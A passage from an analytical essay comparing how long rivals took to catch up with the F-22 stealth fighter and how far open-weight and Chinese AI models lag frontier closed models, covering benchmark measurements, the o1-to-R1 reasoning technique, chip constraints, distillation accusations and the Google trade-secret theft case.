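Larger thefts may have occurred, but the public evidence for them is weaker. Gilli and Gilli write that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), they attribute a similar total to 15 years of theft and say that the data also covered radars, missiles and engines. The amount of data is a poor measure of its value, since one page on how to apply a coating could be more useful than a terabyte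 of maintenance records.

The dates limit how much these thefts can have helped. China had been working on the J-20 for about a decade by 2007, and the aircraft first flew in January 2011. Designers have to settle the general shape of an aircraft years before it flies, so the files probably came too late to determine the J-20's. They could still have helped with coatings, electronics and testing, which took up most of the time between the first flight and entry into service. The wreckage from Serbia arrived earlier, but it came from an aircraft designed in the 1970s. Chinese engineers could have learned something about materials from it, but little about how to shape a fast, agile fighter.

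### Why stolen files may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli use the J-20 to argue that imitating the best weapons has become harder since the nineteenth century, even though stealing information about them has become easier. In their account, an imitator needs "absorptive capacity", meaning the laboratories, machine tools, test ranges and trained staff needed to use someone else's work. It also needs the leading country's tacit knowledge, which files do not supply either and which MacKenzie and Spinardi had stressed for nuclear weapons.

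Their explanation for the change is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others. The number of possible pairs among n parts is

n(n − 1) / 2

so an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most of those parts never affect each other, but a thousand times as many parts can still create far more than a thousand times as many problems. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

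In an interview with the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a component that is perfect in itself but corrodes because of the metal next to it. A thief who builds the component from a stolen drawing and fits it to an aircraft with different neighbouring parts may get a fault that the original never had. Stolen drawings may also be out of date, or contain instructions that make sense only to people who were there when the engineers chose them.

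Complexity also spreads the knowledge among more people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Klaus Fuchs could describe most of an atomic bomb to the Soviets, but no single engineer could do the same for an F-35.

Gilli and Gilli give the example of the Soviet Union, which learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to make them. A stolen secret can be useless without the right tools, though that can change quickly. In the early 1980s, the Soviets bought suitable machines from Japanese and Norwegian companies.

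Their other example is Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. They write in The Washington Post that Moscow obtained blueprints but "couldn't get far". But the Soviet rival, the Tu-144, first flew at the end of 1968, two months before Concorde. It failed in service, carrying passengers for less than a year. The Soviets could build a similar-looking aircraft that flew, but they could not make it reliable, so the length of their lag depends heavily on whether an unreliable aircraft counts as matching Concorde.

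Gilli and Gilli think stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. If so, a rival that got the first 90 per cent free would save at most 60 per cent of the money. A rival stuck on one step near the end could save a great deal by stealing the solution.

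### The Dreadnought comparison

Gilli and Gilli use HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that entered service in 1906, to show that imitation used to be easier. Its steam turbines and all-big-gun main armament made every existing battleship obsolete. Gilli and Gilli say Germany matched it in three to five years.

Germany did so with few of China's advantages. It had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Its navy had known about the idea of a battleship with only big guns since 1903 but kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. The admiral in charge, Alfred von Tirpitz, obstructed research on turbines. China took longer despite having Western investment, Russian advisers, much faster economic growth and large quantities of stolen data.

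The German figure also depends on which event ends the count. *Nassau*, the first German battleship of the new type, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after *Dreadnought*, but it had old-fashioned piston engines. The first German battleship with turbines followed in 1912. Gilli and Gilli's best evidence that the two navies were equal comes from the Battle of Jutland in 1916, ten years after *Dreadnought*, when about 2.3 per cent of German shells and 2.45 per cent of British ones hit their targets. Even so, ten years after the F-22 entered service, China had no stealth fighter in service.

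The political scientist Robert Farley accepted much of this argument but doubted the comparison. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he pointed out that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel, and China seemed to have mastered those better than stealth. He added that export controls and patents also slow the spread of technology, and that legal arms sales may spread it better than hacking does.

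Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat that *Dreadnought* was less of a rearrangement than Farley thought. Turbines had only recently become practical for warships, and navies were still developing the instruments for aiming guns at long range. They also argued that the F-22 was itself a rearrangement, since it combined an improved version of the F-117's stealth with better engines and electronics.

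The second reply is weaker than it may seem. If stealth was already an established technology when the Americans designed the F-22, China had to catch up on work Lockheed had been doing since the 1970s. Germany had no such gap to close in 1906, when it was one of the world's leading industrial countries and Krupp, its main arms manufacturer, already made excellent guns and armour. In the late 1990s, China had produced combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Its longer lag could therefore reflect its low starting point as well as the complexity of modern weapons, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

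Japan's F-2 fighter is a better test, because Japan had a first-rate industry. It developed the aircraft from the American F-16 with American help, after decades of joint weapons production. Gilli and Gilli cite the view that the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to make. Neither secrecy nor general backwardness explains that result, so it is good evidence that building military aircraft takes experience specific to them. Russia's Su-57 is further evidence, though Russia's economic collapse in the 1990s must account for part of the aircraft's lag.

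They also mention an American study that estimated it would cost $10 billion to restart production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011. That is about a quarter of what the original aircraft had cost to buy. This is weaker evidence because the figure measures cost rather than delay, and a manufacturer that has closed its production line must pay for new tools and find new suppliers even if it has lost none of its knowledge.

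Political scientists were the article's main critics. Michael Horowitz, for example, had written earlier that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that closer ties with commercial industry could make them "lootable". Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the article. Farley's distinction helps to narrow the disagreement. A country can struggle to copy a stealth fighter but easily copy missiles or drones, especially if they use parts that commercial companies already make. Gilli and Gilli told Gady that the objection they heard most often was that a country with enough political will finds a way. They answered that some skills take a long time to learn, however much a government wants them.

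### The J-20 since 2019

Gilli and Gilli listed several faults in the J-20, which had been in service for little more than a year when they wrote. Its canards (small wings near the nose) and parts of its sides and rear reflected too much radar. Its flight-control software had problems, and the engine intended for it had exploded on the ground in 2015. In 2018, an anonymous source said that engineers had found no fundamental solution to the engine's problems.

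The engine is the fault that has changed most, since China is now producing J-20s with the WS-15. This does not refute Gilli and Gilli, who said that China might catch up with time and effort, but it makes their 2018 evidence a poor guide to what China can do now.

China has also produced the aircraft in quantity. It publishes no figures, but by 2025 outside analysts generally put the fleet at more than 200. The United States had built fewer than 200 F-22s, but had also delivered more than 1,000 F-35s, many of them to allies. To build so many stealth fighters, China must have trained many of the workers and suppliers that Gilli and Gilli thought it lacked, though numbers alone do not show how precise the work is.

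One comparison of the J-20, at an estimated $100–120 million, with the F-22, at $143 million, put China's saving from imitation at 14 to 20 per cent. Those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, so China may have saved more. Lower Chinese wages could explain some of the saving, and the J-20 is probably not as good an aircraft.

Opinions on the J-20's quality still differ widely. National Security Journal's *I Have Studied Fighter Jets for 3 Decades* reports claims that poor workmanship spoils the aircraft's stealth and that it cannot carry bombs internally. It also argues that controllers on the ground give Chinese pilots too little freedom. The defence website 19FortyFive argues that China can expand production quickly but cannot quickly gain the combat experience that American forces have. Aviation Week's *Face It, China's J-20 Is a Fifth-Generation Fighter* argues, by contrast, that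 the J-20's stealth and sensors give it an advantage over older American fighters, which would make up most of the US Air Force's fighter fleet until 2030.

These judgements are compatible because they compare the J-20 with different opponents. It can be worse than an F-22 and still a serious threat to an F-16. None of the writers can measure how strongly the aircraft reflects radar from each direction, which matters most. Photographs show its shape, but not how well its coatings work or whether its panels fit. American engineers know from combat that at least their first stealth aircraft worked, while the J-20 has never fought.

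China's lag may be shorter for the next generation of stealth aircraft. In December 2024 people in two Chinese cities filmed new combat aircraft without tails, a shape that should reflect even less radar. The US Air Force had announced in September 2020 that it had flown a demonstrator for its own next fighter. If the aircraft are comparable, China's lag in first flights was at least four years, compared with 13 for the J-20 and the F-22. Outsiders cannot tell whether they are comparable, because the Air Force kept its demonstrator secret.

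## How far behind rivals are in AI, and how the lag is measured

Outsiders can compare AI models much more easily than stealth aircraft, because they can give any released model the same tests. By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by two to eight months. The range is wide partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

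### Epoch AI's four-month estimate

Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. Each day's lag is the time since that date, and the average lag is four months.

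Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, which is generous to open-weight models. If they had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

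Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter rule works. It scored 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. No better open-weight model appeared before the study ended on 28 May, so the lag had grown to more than six months by then.

The count could also start earlier. Epoch AI starts counting when the frontier moves past the open-weight model's level, not when a closed model first reaches it. The most recent index leader that Kimi K2.6 had beaten was GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 7 October 2025. Counting from that release would add six weeks to the lag.

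Epoch AI had earlier found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The rise to four months is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, since the choice of rule alone changes the estimate by two months. The gap in scores grew only from about 7 points to 8. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

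### Government tests

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

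p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted estimates of ability and difficulty to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its ability scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had just released, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

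In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched others that were only two months old, including Claude Opus 4.6 from the American company Anthropic. CAISI's results for the two models suggest why the estimates differ.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 79% | 74% |
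| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on the first three tests, which are public, and badly on PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, which are not. This may be because DeepSeek trained the model for the public tests, but some of the difference may also come from the kind of work each test requires. The science and mathematics questions had become too easy to separate strong models. The model also did badly on hacking challenges that CAISI took from an existing platform, though CAISI had to estimate that score from a sample.

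CAISI and Epoch AI disagree less than their headline figures suggest. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5's 150, so Epoch AI's stricter rule would also put it more than eight months behind. The same rule puts Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, only five months behind, although it scored less than two points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error.

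The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It matched each open-weight model to the closed models with similar success rates and compared their release dates.

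AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it had fewer of them.

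Open-weight models lagged closed models by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The lag later shrank, but AISI warned that this improvement might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026 that open-weight developers had yet to match.

### One model with four different lags

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and several people measured how far behind it was. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb (2026), used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The last row of the table applies Epoch AI's stricter rule to the scores Epoch has published.

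| Measurement | Closed model from which the lag counts | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index, stricter rule | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

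The longest lag in the table is twice the shortest, even though Z.ai's knowledge of its rivals' techniques was the same in every row. Measuring the lag in months can also leave out a large difference in ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier, scored 60.

Later figures vary as much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a newer Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind that day.

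Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. It adds that the estimate covers models running in data centres, and that open-weight models small enough to run on a single server are further behind.

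Lags in hacking are mostly longer. Lyptus Research put open-weight models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The Decoder also reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The two-month lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore probably a poor guide to how quickly open-weight developers catch up in hacking.

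### How long a closed model stays in the lead

Companies that keep their weights private also compete with one another. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Open-weight developers took longer to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds, on a separate benchmark, that more than a year passed before Meta's Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4.

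No later model has led for nearly as long. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and they typically kept it for about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure understates the lag between companies, however, because OpenAI's models often took the lead from other OpenAI models. Its o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months before Google overtook it in March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead in April with o3 and kept it for seven months, through three more of its own models, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Each of these two leads lasted about as long as the open-weight lag under Epoch AI's stricter rule.

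Some changes of leader may also not be real, since Epoch AI counts any increase in score, even one within the margin of error. But a rival can match the leader well before overtaking it, so a company may hold the lead for longer than its rival lags behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

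### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

All these figures measure what a model can do. Following a single technique helps show how long a technique stays secret. The best-known recent example is using reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length before it answers.

OpenAI released the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, and that the models did better with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the method and hid the models' full reasoning from users.

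DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, that explained how to train such a model. The training software gives the model a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as a mathematics question, and collects a group of attempts. Each attempt earns a reward, r, mainly for a correct answer. The software then compares the attempt with the rest of its group:

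A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes reasoning with a positive A more likely and reasoning with a negative A less likely. Suppose one attempt in four is correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The correct attempt gets an A of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. In an experiment that used only this training, the share of problems DeepSeek's model solved in a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added examples of clearly written reasoning and further rounds of training.

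DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Raschka also gets a lag of 130 days by comparing test scores. The estimate changes greatly with different start and end dates.

| Start | End | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First press report of OpenAI's internal work, November 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 14 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Preview of R1 on DeepSeek's website, November 2024 | 10 weeks |
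| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Full version of o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 46 days |

Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had made progress on a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at a schoolchild's level. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry and aimed to improve reasoning. If Q* was an early form of the o1 technique, OpenAI had the technique for at least nine months before releasing anything that used it, and counting those months more than triples the lag.

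Fourteen months probably overstates how long DeepSeek took to catch up, because it runs from an early result at OpenAI to a finished product at DeepSeek. A fair comparison would need the date of DeepSeek's first promising result, which is not public. The 130 days don't show how long a company with no experience of reinforcement learning would have needed, because DeepSeek had begun part of the work before o1-preview appeared. It had published the formula above in February 2024, in a paper on training models to do mathematics.

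The 46-day figure depends on DeepSeek's claim that R1 performed about as well as the full version of o1. Independent tests were less favourable. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. On Epoch AI's index, even the improved R1 of May 2025 scored slightly below o1, though the difference was within the margin of error. By that measure, DeepSeek took more than five months to roughly match o1.

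### Why scores are a poor guide to technique

Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent results as well as the developers' figures. But it found that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. AISI, by contrast, thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not try to find the settings that would get the best results from them.

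Release dates can also distort the measured lag, because a company may keep its best model to itself for months. This usually hides part of the leader's advantage, as it did while OpenAI was working on Q*. Followers also hold models back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. That delay is nearly a quarter of a two-month lag, though it would matter little when comparing fighter aircraft.

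A company may also choose to publish only a weaker model. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored below its own o1 of the previous December. By Epoch AI's stricter rule, OpenAI's open-weight model was more than seven months behind OpenAI itself, even though the company knew its own techniques. Chinese companies keep some models closed too. In May 2026 Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored higher than any open-weight model, so the open-weight lag did not measure how far behind Chinese developers were.

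Even a perfect measure of capability would not give the idea lag. A company may know a rival's technique for months before it has the chips to use it, so the measured lag would be longer than the idea lag. It may also match the rival's scores without learning the technique, either by using another method or by distillation (training on the outputs of the rival's model). Because OpenAI, unlike DeepSeek, did not publish its method, outsiders still can't tell whether the two companies trained their reasoning models in the same way.

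## Why AI lags run to months and weapons lags ran to years

DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, while the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first American test. The Soviet lag was eleven times as long, but atomic secrets didn't last eleven times as long. By Ord's estimate, key atomic ideas reached the Soviets between two months and two years after each breakthrough; the Soviets spent most of the four years building the bomb.

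Ord also counts from the breakthrough, which the Americans kept secret, while the 130 days start with a public release. The AI lag was 14 months if counted from the first press report of OpenAI's work on reasoning, and that is well within Ord's range. Ideas may therefore have spread about as fast in AI as in the atomic projects. The larger difference is in how long rivals then needed to build something.

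Ord's warning about AI holds only if rivals can build quickly once they have the idea, as AI developers often can. He argues that even a developer with security as tight as that of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two years, which would leave rivals only just behind and the leader with almost no time to spend on safety. The Soviets got the key ideas for the bomb that quickly but were still four years behind.

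Most AI lags are also what scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls backward-looking gaps. They measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast. In 1948 nobody could have measured a backward-looking gap in atomic bombs, because the Soviets had no bomb yet. An average AI lag of four months means that a follower can match a frontier model about four months old, but matching the newest one could take more or less time than that.

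### Chips in place of reactors

The Soviet project had to find uranium and build a reactor before it could make plutonium. An AI company can usually try a new training technique on the chips it already has, and can rent more. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model there on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

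A shortage of chips is also a smaller obstacle than a shortage of uranium. A reactor needs a minimum amount of uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so Kurchatov could do little with the couple of tonnes he had. A developer with too few chips can still train a smaller model or train for longer.

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. This is a smaller handicap than it sounds, because the frontier moves so fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute go about three times as far. Together these increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. A rival with the same algorithms and a sixteenth of the chips is therefore behind by

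log 16 / log 15 ≈ 1.02 years

or about 12 months. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate a lag of about 13 months from compute alone. Chinese models actually trail by about six and a half months, so something else must be making up half of the expected lag.

Making the chips takes much longer. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China still cannot make the best chips. If it could neither buy nor rent them, its lag in AI might grow to resemble its lag in jet engines. Restrictions on renting already seem to matter. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had allegedly postponed releases because it had lost access to chips. It suggested that tighter rules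 on chips and distillation could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months.

### Quick experiments and code that runs

AI developers can often test a change in days or weeks, while a maker of turbine blades may wait months to learn whether a change in the casting process has helped. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, that is 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on a cluster of 2,000 chips. A trial with 1 per cent of that compute would take the same cluster 14 hours.

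DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A developer needs many trials, and one with few chips can't run many at once, so fast trials help a rich follower more than a poor one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

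Software also records more of its makers' skill than a drawing does. A foundry with a drawing of a turbine blade must still learn the right casting temperatures and timings through long practice. The equivalent settings for an AI training method are stored in a file, so an engineer who has the software can run the same steps.

The code may still depend on a particular kind of chip. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has been rewriting its software for Huawei's chips to rely less on Nvidia's. This is a little like the conversion from inches to millimetres that slowed the Soviet copy of the B-29. But once one team has converted a program, everyone else can copy the result for free.

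### People who move and ideas that occur to several people

Nobody from Los Alamos went to work on the Soviet bomb, but AI researchers often change employers, and they take their experience with them even if they leave every file behind. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Researchers also carry knowledge between countries. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists returning researchers among the ways American work adds to Chinese capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds blog posts and San Francisco house parties. Nobody has measured how many months any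 of this saves. Britain had about two dozen people who had worked at Los Alamos and still needed five years to build a bomb, so experienced staff may save little time when other steps are slow.

Rivals in AI also start from the same published research. The transformer and reinforcement learning from human ratings were both in print by 2017, and seven months before o1-preview came out, DeepSeek published the formula it later used for R1. When many people know the same things, several of them often have the next idea at once, as three physicists did with the chain reaction in 1939. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it in the previous six years.

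The number of rivals matters too, as an invented example shows. Suppose each rival has a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret technique in any given month. The chance that at least one of n rivals has found it after m months is

1 − 0.95^(n × m)

The chance that at least one rival has caught up passes one half after about 13 and a half months with one rival, and after a little over two months with six. AI lags usually end when the first rival catches up, so they are shorter when there are more rivals, even if each company works no faster.

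But even good teams miss some simple ideas. Ord describes how the American programme went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons. A bomb that used slow neutrons would have fizzled, because the heat would have driven the uranium apart too soon. British scientists had to explain the problem and the solution to the Americans. The Germans seem never to have considered fast neutrons.

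### Learning from a rival's answers

Language models produce text and are trained on text, so developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and it has no equivalent for a weapon such as a stealth aircraft, which is not raw material for building another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, since developers often distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

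Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why distillation can save so much work. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model finds solutions by trial and error. A follower can train on those solutions and skip much of the search. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful model.

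Chinese researchers tried this with o1 within about two months of o1-preview's release. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train an Alibaba model, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents.

American companies and agencies made much larger accusations in 2026. SCSP, an American policy group, collects several in its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, and the NSA, CISA and FBI make the broadest in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

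| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Five Chinese companies | Over 180 million messages in five months |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Millions of exchanges with several American models since at least late 2024 |

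Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Distillation is not illegal, according to The Straits Times, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

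The American agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train both V3 and R1. Distillation may have helped, but it is unlikely to fully explain R1, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and DeepSeek's model improved greatly in an experiment that used only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also accounts for only about 150,000 of the roughly 45 million Claude exchanges in SCSP's count, though the agencies say that Chinese companies also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

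### How much time distillation saves

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap between Chinese and American models. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. At fifteenfold growth a year, four times the compute is worth

log 4 / log 15 ≈ 0.51 years

or about six months, which is almost exactly the difference between the 13-month lag that chips alone would predict and the actual one. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both calculations probably assume that capability follows effective compute.

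ChinaTalk gives a similar total but counts more than distillation. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies closely. The time saved also comes from copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buying the same training tasks more cheaply, and theft. If ChinaTalk is right about the total, distillation alone must save less time than the Institute for Progress thinks. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

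Some people think these estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model a very good start but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several reasons, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

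People also disagree about how good the copies are. An April 2026 White House memorandum said that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

The history of the gap doesn't settle the question. On SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, Chinese models were about 26 points behind American ones in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 came out and 9 points behind by November 2025. If Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale from late 2024, the distillation did not stop the gap from widening again in 2025.

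Better evidence may come from attempts to stop distillation. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it doubts the effect will last. If distillation does save six months, the Chinese lag should grow towards a year. But the American government tightened the rules on renting chips in the same autumn, so a longer lag would have two possible causes.

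Distillation also can't put a follower ahead of the leader, because a company that has caught up has no better model to copy. This fits Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that the best Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind.

### The theft from Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets helped a rival much less than the Soviet spies did. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described the chips in Google's data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work as a single supercomputer.

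Ding meanwhile founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023. The document mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

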